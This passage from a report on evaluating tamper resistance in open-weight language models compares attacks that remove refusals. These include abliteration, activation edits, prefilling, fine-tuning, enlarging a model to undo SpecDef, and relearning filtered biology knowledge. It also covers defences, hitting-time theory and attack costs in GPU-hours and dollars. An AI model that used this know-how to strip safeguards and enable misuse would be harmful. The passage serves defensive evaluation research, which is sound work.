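A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily become more useful to a criminal. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. For a claim about help with hacking, the security score is the more relevant measure.

As in tests of fine-tuning, a harm score can also flatter a defence that has broken the model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared seven defences under five attacks without training, on eight models. On a Qwen2.5 model, a defence called AMRA had the lowest average harm score, 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the undefended model. But only 53 percent of its answers addressed the question. The researchers therefore combined harm with other measures:

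score = (1 − harm) × Q × R

Q is the lowest of three shares: the share of answers that are coherent, the share of answers that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. R is the share of its original MMLU score that the model keeps, capped at 1. AMRA scored about 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 = 0.42, worse than the 0.47 with no defence. INSEP, the researchers' own defence, scored 0.86.

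This formula is useful for ranking defences. For a graded claim, separate thresholds for harm and ability are better, because in the formula a high value for one factor can partly make up for a low value in another.

### Why refusal safeguards are exposed

An edit can remove a refusal with little effort because the model still has the ability to do what it was refusing to do. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work that found fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely changes the capabilities themselves.

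An ignorance safeguard should hold up better, since suppressing a signal inside the model cannot supply facts it never learned. The limited evidence so far fits this. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted activation attacks when the test scored each answer separately. Hossain and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues tested only safeguards that rely on refusal.

The scoring method should match the safeguard. After an edit, a model trained on filtered data may agree to every request about dangerous viruses but get the details wrong. A compliance score would record this as a complete failure, even though the safeguard worked. Tests of a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge should therefore measure that knowledge.

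### Defences trained against edits

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training. According to the abstract, ART reduces the success of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by "10%-20%". These figures are evidently percentage points, and they roughly match the reduction from adding ART to an existing defence. On a small Gemma model, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 80 to 64 percent when added to SEAM and from 76 to 55 percent when added to TAR. The reduction was larger when ART was used alone, from 93 to 49 percent.

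ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning, which succeeded 77 percent of the time on the larger Llama model with or without it. It also made the small Gemma model refuse 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none, while the quality of its other answers fell only slightly. Adding ART to TAR, however, reduced refusals of harmless requests from 13.5 to 5 percent.

A defence trained against one kind of edit may not stop others. When Brugere and colleagues tested ART on the Qwen2.5 model, ART cut the harm score from 0.80 to 0.16 under a standard edit, but only from 0.85 to 0.60 under an automated tool that searches for its own settings. Casper and colleagues similarly observe that tamper-resistant training methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and that training against more varied attacks might make the resistance more general.

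These defences have also done poorly in outside tests. ReFAT, which also simulates such edits in training, cut the attack's success rate from 53 to 10 percent on a Llama 3 model in its developers' tests, according to Young. Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT with its published settings and found that the defended version scored below the undefended one on five of eight models. They promote a rival defence, and their score also penalises poor answers, but Hossain and colleagues likewise found little benefit from ReFAT.

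*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes a defence that spreads the refusal over more of the answer. The test covered three models and used the edit that removed the most refusals while keeping coherence above 70 percent, which works as a utility floor. Young reports that refusals dropped by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for ordinary models. This is a strong result against one attack, but a graded claim would need results against several.

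INSEP, which works by making harmful and harmless requests look alike to the attacker's method, has better evidence than most defenses. Brugere and colleagues tested it with five attacks and repeated training runs, and its harm score on the Qwen2.5 model stayed at or below 0.17 under every attack. But they did not test an attacker who adapts the edit to the defended model. They also have not released any defended models, so outsiders would have to rebuild INSEP before they could try to refute the claim.

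### Combined attacks

Results for two separate attacks don't reveal what they will do together. Against a SEAM model with 3 billion parameters, a prefilled answer succeeded 20 percent of the time and abliteration 41 percent. If the two had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on

1 − (0.80 × 0.59) ≈ 53 percent

of requests. The combined attack succeeded on 80 percent. Against the largest TAR model, on a different set of requests, adding a prefilled answer to abliteration reduced success from 62 to 43 percent.

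A combined attack therefore needs its own test, with one budget for the whole attack. Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since four attack classes can be combined in 11 ways, even ignoring their order. A tester could start with the six pairs and add fine-tuning to any edit that almost worked. Attackers can always use the better of the two attacks alone, so a weak combined result should never raise a grade.

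### The lowest grade counts

A model's overall grade should be its lowest grade across the attack classes and combinations that the claim covers. Brugere and colleagues' harm scores for a small Llama 3.2 model show why:

| Attack | No defence | INSEP | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful edit | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 100 steps of fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Both defences do very well against edits but make no real difference to fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because it barely separates the seven defences, which all score within 0.07 of the undefended model. That choice makes sense for ranking defences against edits. For an overall grade, though, the fine-tuning result is the most important one in the study, because an attacker who fails with an edit can fine-tune instead.

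An average score would hide this kind of weakness. On the Qwen2.5 model, the defence LAT held the harm score to 0.002 against prefilled answers and 0.11 against one type of edit. Its average over the five attacks was 0.35, clearly better than the undefended model's 0.50. But the automated tool raised the harm score to 0.86, about the same as with no defence.

The rule gives developers a reason to cover fewer attacks, since adding a class of attack can lower the overall grade but never raise it. A scheme could prevent this by reserving the term "overall grade" for claims that cover at least fine-tuning, weight edits, activation edits and prefilled answers. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning could still publish "grade 2 for fine-tuning only", and a buyer should treat the other classes as ungraded.

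## Whether theory can extend a result beyond the tested budget

A test covers only the attacks that somebody ran. If every attack tested at up to 100 GPU-hours has failed, a developer may want to claim something about 1,000 GPU-hours, which nobody has tested. The developer needs a reason to believe that learning stays slow beyond the tested range. Several lines of theory might supply one, but so far they have done more to rule out such reasons than to provide them.

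### Hitting time

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a precise way to state what the developer would have to prove. Fix a set of attack data and an attack protocol, meaning which weights the attacker trains, with which optimiser, step sizes and random sampling. Write L for the model's average error on the attack data, known as the loss, and θₜ for the weights after t updates. The loss hitting time τ is the first update at which the expected loss falls to a chosen level ε:

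τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

E is the average over the randomness in the attack. If the loss never gets that low, τ is infinite.

A certificate is a lower bound on τ that the developer calculates from a property of the released model. If it covers a family of attacks, it has to hold for the fastest of them. With a valid certificate of 50,000 updates, nobody would need to run that many updates to know that the loss stays above ε before that point.

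Such a certificate would still not be a graded claim. It is stated in updates rather than GPU-hours, and it leaves out any work the attacker does before training starts. It also concerns an average over runs, not the attacker's best run. Finally, the loss on the attack data can fall because the model memorises those answers without becoming more useful on other questions.

### Learning fast from nothing

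The paper shows that a model with no information about a topic doesn't necessarily learn it slowly, so a certificate can't rest only on how little the model knows. The paper measures information as mutual information, which is zero when one thing reveals nothing about another.

In this example, a model has to learn to repeat its input x, which is always +1 or −1. Its prediction is a·b·x, where a and b are its only weights, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². If a is 0, the model answers 0 whatever the input, so its answers contain no information about the right ones. The paper compares the top and bottom rows of this table, and the middle row is an added case. All three models train by plain gradient descent with step size 1, and ε is 0.01.

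| Released weights | Loss at release | Loss after one update | Hitting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 update |
| a = 0, b = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 5 updates |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

Nobody could tell these models apart by querying them. They differ in b, which acts like a useful skill the model already has and only needs to connect to the task. The infinite hitting time also gives little assurance, because an attacker can set b to 1 by hand and get the model that learns in one update.

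A certificate based only on mutual information can't certify resistance beyond one update when that information is zero. This assumes that the certificate must cover models like the one in the top row and attacks that include plain gradient descent. The result applies both to information in the weights about a particular set of harmful documents, which complete filtering can reduce to zero, and to information in the model's internal representation about the right answers, which unlearning tries to remove.

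The paper also considers models that retain some information. Different weights can compute exactly the same function but learn at different speeds, and an attacker can switch between them before training, so a certificate has to hold for the fastest-learning version. In one experiment, BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, took 280 updates to relearn two categories of news story after unlearning. A different set of weights that gave identical answers took 25. That comparison used a single seed, but the paper reports a similar effect on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

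Slow learning can also result from the tester's settings. In another experiment, several versions of a small model started with no information about news categories and gave identical answers. At the same learning rate, one version typically relearned the categories in a single update, one took 306, and one still had not relearned them after 500. The paper proves that a suitably higher learning rate makes the slow versions learn exactly as fast as the quick one.

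Filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, according to the paper. But a developer who has shown that the knowledge is gone also has to test how quickly an attacker can restore it.

### Slowing training by reshaping the weights

Another approach leaves the model's knowledge in place and makes any further training slow. Gradient descent is like walking downhill in fog, taking longer steps where the slope is steeper. In a narrow valley with steep sides, a long step lands higher up the opposite side, so the steps must be short. Curvature measures how sharply the slope changes. If the highest curvature is C, a safe step size is about 1/C.

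Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, used this idea to "lock" a model against training on any task. They compare the lock to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and music, and discuss the laws against circumventing it. People have often broken copy protection, which makes the comparison somewhat discouraging. A lock on all training also removes one of the main reasons to release weights, which is to let other people adapt them.

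SpecDef, the version in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, multiplies the largest singular values of the weight matrices in a few layers. A matrix's largest singular value is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. SpecDef compensates for the change elsewhere in the model, so the model's answers barely change, but the curvature rises enormously.

Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature is at least the chosen matrix's largest singular value, multiplied by factors that depend on the surrounding layers and how well they line up with that matrix. If they line up badly, this lower bound can be close to zero, so the defender also has to choose the layers and multipliers by experiment.

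Two standard formulas link curvature to training time. Write d for the distance between the released weights and the ones the attacker wants, and ε for the required precision:

- plain gradient descent: (C·d)² / ε² steps
- Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible guarantee for methods that use only slopes: √(2C·d² / ε) − 1 steps

Multiplying C by 10,000 multiplies the figure for plain gradient descent by 100 million, but the figure for Nesterov's method by only about 100.

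Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but a particular attack may need far fewer. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* raises this objection to earlier curvature-based defences. For example, the loss ½(1000x² + y²) curves 1,000 times more sharply in one direction than in the other. The standard guarantee is only that the squared distance to the minimum shrinks by at least 0.1 percent per step. But gradient descent with a step size of 1/1000 reaches the minimum in one step if it starts from x = 1 and y = 0.

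The same paper derives the kind of bound a certificate needs, a minimum loss that must remain after t steps. The bounds depend on the curvature and on the slopes along the attacker's whole route, so the defender needs a flat plateau as well as uneven curvature. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, limited step sizes and a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, but a language model's loss doesn't have that shape. A developer also can't measure the slopes along a route that nobody has taken yet.

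The experimental evidence for SpecDef is better than the formulas alone would suggest. With a multiplier of 1 million, every fine-tuning run wrecked a Llama 3.1 model, at all five learning rates. Rosati and colleagues also tried Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, three optimisers that account for the shape of the loss. Muon did best but still failed once the multiplier reached 100,000. Smaller multipliers sometimes helped the attacker. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 let the attack reach its target in about 16 steps instead of 580, although at least one run also damaged the model.

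### What an informed attacker can undo

In all those tests, the attacker left the model's structure unchanged. Enlarging the model undoes SpecDef, and Rosati and colleagues' proof gives a sufficient size. If the largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce it to the kth root of M by making the model about k times larger. For example, tripling the model's size reduces a value of 1 billion to 1,000. If the defender raises M a thousandfold, to 1 trillion, the attacker can still reduce it to 1,000 by quadrupling the model's size.

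They tested this on a language model with 360 million parameters and applied SpecDef to every layer. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required making the model about four times larger, and undoing 10 million required making it about ten times larger. At 10 million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The model's original safeguard had failed within 10 steps. If the enlarged model also needs about 10, SpecDef makes the attack take 75 seconds instead of 27.

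The proof covers only methods that slow training by raising curvature while keeping the model's answers the same. It assumes that inputs are limited in size and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals much, which is roughly true of ordinary models. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work needs methods that don't amount to controlling training speed.

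A theorem like this helps evaluators by limiting the grade a defence can earn. An evaluator who knows the budget an attack needs on the unprotected model can add the budget needed to enlarge the model and see whether the grade changes. For SpecDef on a small model, the grade almost certainly would not change.

### Gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes blocking only the routes through which a model would learn a forbidden topic. Many language models contain gates, which control how much of a signal passes. When a gate's input is very negative, its output hardly responds to small changes in that input, so training has little effect on the weights that feed it. The researchers briefly train a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and note which gates it starts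 to use. They then train the original model to keep those gates in the unresponsive range.

Their theory bounds what an attacker gains from one small update. Write η for the step size, g for the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden topic, and K for a constant that limits how fast the forbidden score can change:

gain ≤ η · K · |g| + terms of order η²

Sealing is meant to make g small at release. The bound doesn't extend to the thousandth update, because earlier updates can reopen the gates. Li and colleagues found that an attack partly reversed the sealing.

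The main test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, so it needed no dangerous material. Li and colleagues trained six models on 180 of these authors and treated the other 20 as the forbidden topic. They split the questions about each forbidden author into two sets of ten. The defender and attacker used different sets in the "disjoint" test and the same questions in the "identical" test.

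Gradient sealing came first or second among nine defences in 34 of 36 comparisons. The ranking makes it look better than it was, as the largest model shows. These scores measure how much of the forbidden answers Qwen3.5-9B could reproduce after five passes through the attack data, from 0 to 100:

| Defence | Identical questions | Disjoint questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| NPO+SAM, a robust unlearning method | 48.1 | 93.0 |
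| Gradient sealing | 45.1 | 92.9 |

The protection disappeared when the attacker used different questions about the same authors, as a real attacker would. Sealing worked better on some smaller models. Among attacked versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that stayed useful, it cut the highest score in the disjoint test from 50 to 28.

Li and colleagues also tested a Zephyr model that already had hazardous knowledge. After 125 updates, the sealed model scored 34 percent on biology, compared with 65 percent for the undefended model. But a model treated with RMU, an older unlearning method, scored 35 percent. Rosati and colleagues had defeated RMU on a different model by fine-tuning it for an average of 40 steps or fewer at four of five learning rates. The attack on the sealed model was therefore probably too weak to show much about its resistance.

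An attacker may also be able to avoid the sealed routes. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues blocked all learning through the 10 percent of channels they expected to matter most, which reduced the attacker's gain by only 24 percent. In a longer comparison on a small Qwen model, the sealed version stayed ahead of its closest alternatives for ten passes through the data, but its lead shrank. The researchers say this doesn't establish uniformly slower learning.

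### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers routinely make claims about attack budgets too large to test. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that checked a billion billion keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the time. This estimate assumes that no attack on the cipher is much faster than trying every key. Nobody has proved that for the ciphers in common use, but experts have spent decades looking for such an attack.

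Some cryptographic systems also come with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the system could also solve a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. Failed attempts to solve that problem then count as evidence that the system is secure. If somebody finds a fast solution, people can tell from the reductions which systems to stop trusting.

No safeguard for open weights has a comparable foundation. A reduction would have to show that anyone who made the model harmful within the budget could also quickly solve a problem for which experts have long failed to find a fast method. Nobody has found a suitable problem, partly because a released model has no secret key of the kind encryption relies on, and partly because training the model on poisons uses the same procedure as training it on cookery.

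Some researchers have therefore tried to reintroduce a secret. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* rewrites a model with a secret key so that editing it takes less work for people who have the key. The proof covers one narrow type of edit in a two-layer linear model. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, by Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, ties a model cryptographically to authorised hardware, which protects it from attackers who have the weights but not the hardware. This might suit a company that ships a model inside its own devices, but it doesn't help with a model that anyone should be able to run on their own computer.

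### Which extrapolations are defensible

Extending the result of a successful attack to larger budgets requires no theory. If an attack succeeds with 400 GPU-hours, the model also fails at every larger budget, because an attacker with more can stop at 400. A failed attack, however, doesn't show that the model would withstand a larger budget. Zloczower and colleagues repeat advice from older research on adversarial attacks, which recommends plotting success against the number of iterations and checking that doubling the number doesn't increase success.

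Even extending a failure to smaller budgets requires care. The first 100 steps of a 3,000-step run are not the best possible 100-step attack, because long runs often begin with a very low learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own curves.

Measurements of attack success at increasing budgets can support predictions within one attack family. *HARC* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker fine-tuned several defended versions of a Llama 3.1 model, with measurements every 20 steps. The paper's own defence failed after about 160 harmful examples, much like ordinary safety training, while circuit breaking kept some resistance until about 400. It is reasonable to predict that 300 similar examples would defeat the HARC model, while circuit breaking would still offer some resistance. This prediction applies only to this model, this kind of data and this way of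 fine-tuning. No attack on a third defence, RepBend, succeeded at any point, but only because that model already refused nearly everything.

Curves that have barely risen are the least safe to extrapolate, though also the most tempting. Suppose a model's harm score is 0.05 after 100 GPU-hours, 0.06 after 200 and 0.07 after 300. A straight line through these points reaches a harm threshold of 0.5 at 4,600 GPU-hours. But the score could start rising steeply after 350 GPU-hours and reach the threshold much sooner. Smartcard evaluators may extrapolate beyond their testing time only when well-understood measurements show how the attack effort grows, and nobody has established such a relationship for tampering with weights.

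The grade should stop at the largest budget tested, but a developer can publish a forecast next to it, along with the curve and the attack family behind the forecast. Forecasts about how defences rank are safer than forecasts about failure. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its defence, PATCHER, consistently led other methods as the attacks grew longer. That is some reason to expect PATCHER to stay ahead in a slightly longer attack of the same kind, but not to expect any particular harm score.

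No curve for fine-tuning supports a claim about an untried class of attack, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* showed with training-free attacks. Large models therefore still cannot reach Grade 4 of the illustrative scale, which requires a certificate. The nearest available bounds cover only plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss.

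## Two worked assessments: a model trained on filtered data and a model fine-tuned for the worst case

Two published studies give enough detail to fill in most of the template for a graded claim, though neither team set out to make one. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data without text about hazardous biology and measured how well the resulting gap in knowledge survived fine-tuning. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. The filtering study supports a claim that a safeguard is hard to undo, while OpenAI's study supports a claim that undoing the safeguards would not make the model dangerous enough to matter.

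### How the filter worked and what it cost

O'Brien and colleagues had more than 400 million documents to check, so they began with a test that took little compute. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The "strong" filter removed all the others. The "weak" filter did the same for the main stage of training, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept roughly half of them.

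In tests, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but between 42 and 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. Casper and colleagues consider this loss of harmless text a drawback of the method.

Running both stages on all the data took 0.83 percent as many operations as training one model. It took 18 percent as much GPU time, presumably because filtering used the chips much less efficiently. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. However, a developer only has to filter a dataset once and can then train several models on it.

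### What the filtered models knew

These are the models' scores before any attack, in percent:

| Model | Biological threats, multiple choice | Biological threats, answers scored separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

A model that guesses would score about 25 percent on either biology test. The weak filter's higher general score comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. The fair conclusion is that general ability barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text from the training data could still affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

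A filtered model might also do badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 such questions. Both gained about two points on biological threats, so the gap between them remained.

The filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from biology paper abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the models were fine-tuned.

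The researchers argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because anyone who can give a model the right document can also read it. That is convincing when someone needs a single fact, but less so when a beginner has a stack of technical papers and needs help understanding and combining them.

### Converting 10,000 steps into money

Each step of the main fine-tuning attack used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in total. The whole attack used 305 million tokens, which works out to about 9,300 steps, close to the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues report.

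The figure of 34 GPU-hours per run assumes that each of the four runs took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) instead treats 17 hours as the total for all four runs, and estimates about 10 GPU-hours for a full fine-tuning run.

The original training supports the lower figure. It processed 550 billion tokens in 15,600 GPU-hours, or about 35 million per GPU-hour. At that speed, 305 million tokens take about nine hours on one GPU. The estimates of $140 per attack and 61,000 GPU-hours for training from scratch are both based on the slower speed, so they are probably three to four times too high.

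The cost of a run is:

steps × tokens per step ÷ tokens per GPU-hour × price per GPU-hour

9,300 × 32,768 ÷ 30.5 million × $4.59 ≈ $46

The price is the on-demand rate in JarvisLabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026). At this rate a step costs half a cent, and the attack takes about five hours on two GPUs. Other rates come from the same page and from Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026):

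| Type of rental | Price per GPU-hour | One attack (10 GPU-hours) | Grade 2 limit (100 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JarvisLabs, spot | $2.29 | $23 | $229 |
| Hyperbolic, July 2026 | $3.49 | $35 | $349 |
| JarvisLabs, on demand | $4.59 | $46 | $459 |
| CoreWeave | $6.31 | $63 | $631 |
| Largest cloud companies, on demand | up to $10.60 | $106 | $1,060 |

Both pages come from companies that rent out GPUs and want their rivals to look expensive, but an individual could afford the attack even at the highest price.

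GPU prices also rose, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from $1.70 an hour for a one-year H100 contract in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A claim stated in dollars would have seemed to get 38 percent stronger in those five months, although the model had not changed. GPU-hours are a better unit for the claim, with a dated price beside them to show what an attacker would pay.

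### A provisional grade for Deep Ignorance

With these figures, the template looks like this for the strongly filtered model:

| Field | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Stated | A named public model with 6.9 billion parameters |
| Protected outcome | Stated | Knowledge related to biological threats, on two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio |
| Attacks covered | Stated | Full and low-rank fine-tuning, and attacks on activations |
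| Attacks excluded | Inferable | Supplying a relevant passage, with or without fine-tuning |
| Budget | Inferable | About 10 GPU-hours per run, with data that researchers can apply for |
| Harm threshold | Missing | |
| Utility floor | Missing | |
| Strength | Inferable | Grade 1 for fine-tuning only |
| Evidence | Stated | Developer-tested, with four long runs at one learning rate |
| Cheapest known success | Missing | |
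| Expiry | Missing | |

The missing harm threshold causes the most trouble, because it lets two teams draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting up to 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost performance, and conclude that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. If a threshold had been set in advance, they could not disagree about whether the safeguard survived 10,000 steps.

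A threshold halfway between guessing and the unfiltered model's score would be 30.7 percent when answers are scored separately, and the strongly filtered model scores well below that before any attack. On the multiple-choice version, the threshold would be 34 percent, but the same model scores 35.4 percent before any attack, so a claim that used this test and threshold would already be false at release.

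Four runs of about 10 GPU-hours each reasonably support grade 1, which has a limit of one GPU-hour, if the model stayed below the 30.7 percent threshold throughout. They can't support grade 2, which has a limit of 100 GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks to be as strong as possible, but the long runs all used the same learning rate, and other defences have held at one learning rate and failed at another.

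In practice the filter protects nothing here, because the researchers released the unfiltered model too, which was sensible for research on models this weak.

### What other teams have found since

There is little outside evidence on these models. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing what a model learned from which data, includes a case study in which researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly hazardous biology papers. When they retrained the model without the most influential 10 percent of the tokens, its error on the biology evaluation rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10 percent at random. The study did not test resistance, but if so much of the useful content is in a small part of the data, an attacker with well-chosen documents might need far fewer than 305 million tokens.

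Tests of filtering on other models have been less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences, on data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the proteins they had removed. After 12 to 20 hours of fine-tuning on one H100, at a cost of $47 to $79, even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted viral sequences as well as its counterpart trained on unfiltered data. The fine-tuning data was free because viral sequences are public.

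The cost did rise with model size, and the researchers suggest that it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But if it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, as it roughly did between their two largest models, recovery at 70 billion parameters would still cost under $2,000.

Filtering has also shown a smaller advantage over other methods in some tests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, fine-tuning needed only 1.5 times as much text to undo the removal of whole documents as to undo the unlearning method RMU. It needed 13 times as much text as for RMU to undo the removal of individual medical words and phrases.

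In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. With 1 billion parameters, a model that was only filtered needed 0.10 million tokens, and one with the added suppression needed 2.09 million, 20 times as many. The ratio was three in the smallest model and grew with model size.

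At a typical speed for an H100, twenty times as much computing still takes only about half a minute, instead of two seconds. These medical tests probably make recovery look too easy, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while answering specialist questions requires facts. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one when the attack ended.

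### How OpenAI attacked its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. With only mild tuning of the settings, this reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's abilities. This result alone rules out any strong claim about the model's refusal safeguard.

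They then tried to give gpt-oss dangerous abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist datasets, some internal to OpenAI. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises with a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

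The imagined attacker has strong technical skills, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. At $4.59 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 218,000 GPU-hours, more than 20 times the limit for grade 3. Wallace and colleagues do not say how much compute their own runs used.

The danger threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. No test measures this directly, so the researchers compared the tampered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High.

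In biology, the tampered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It also generally scored highest among the open-weight models on the internal tests, but the researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so its real lead was probably smaller.

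Training for cybersecurity achieved little. The model still scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the tampered model did not reach High in either field.

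| Field | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Inferable | gpt-oss-120b, although the tests used a near-final version |
| Protected outcome | Stated | High capability in biology or cybersecurity |
| Attacks covered | Stated | Reinforcement learning against refusals and for dangerous ability, with tools |
| Attacks excluded | Inferable | Restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out |
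| Budget | Inferable | An attacker with millions of dollars, but no figure for the actual tests |
| Harm threshold | Stated | High, defined in words, with o3 as a stand-in |
| Utility floor | Inferable | Not needed, because the attacker wants a more able model |
| Strength | Missing | No claim about how hard the safeguards are to remove |
| Evidence | Stated | Developer-tested, with some outside evaluations |
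| Cheapest known success | Missing | Refusals fell to nearly zero, at an unreported cost |
| Expiry | Missing | |

### When a capability claim can replace a resistance grade

OpenAI's claim has much the same form as a claim of tamper resistance. Write D for dangerous ability and d for the level at which it becomes unacceptable. The claim is that, for every covered attack a within the budget,

D(M_a) < d

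This claim does not depend on any safeguard. If it is true, an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains no dangerous capability, so it doesn't matter how long removal takes. A resistance grade is useful only for a model that would cross the threshold without its safeguards.

The replacement works only for the harms that the developer tested. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity, so their result does not cover fraud or harassment, which a much weaker model may be capable enough to assist. A developer who relied on refusals to prevent those harms would still need a resistance grade, and gpt-oss has little chance of a good one.

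The threshold also has to be absolute. Showing that a tampered model is no worse than its rivals supports a different claim, that the release adds little risk. Suppose each new open-weight model is 3 points more dangerous than the best one before it, and every developer calls 3 points immaterial. After ten releases, the best available model is 30 points more dangerous, even though every developer followed its own rule. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk too.

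### How the claim ages

Better tools can make a capability claim false without any change to the weights. A better agent program might fix many of the failures in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, for example by tracking time or dividing the work among several copies of the model. The researchers used simple tools and list this as a limitation. They also estimate that the tampered model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of the professional-level exercises, which becomes less of an obstacle as computing gets cheaper. Anyone can check whether the claim still holds by running the released weights with current tools on the same kind of exercises.

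Being weaker than o3 still means what it did in 2025, but newer models are more capable, so it no longer places a model near the frontier. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 was a useful stand-in for "not yet dangerous" only for a short time. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

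A claim about added risk can become easier to defend over time, because stronger open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 give attackers a better alternative. The absolute claim might be false by now, but it also matters less. Both claims therefore need a date, and the claim about added risk also needs a list of the models used for comparison.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is much larger than gpt-oss. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time (Willison 2026, *Inkling*). Willison says its model card is much shorter than he expects from an American AI laboratory.

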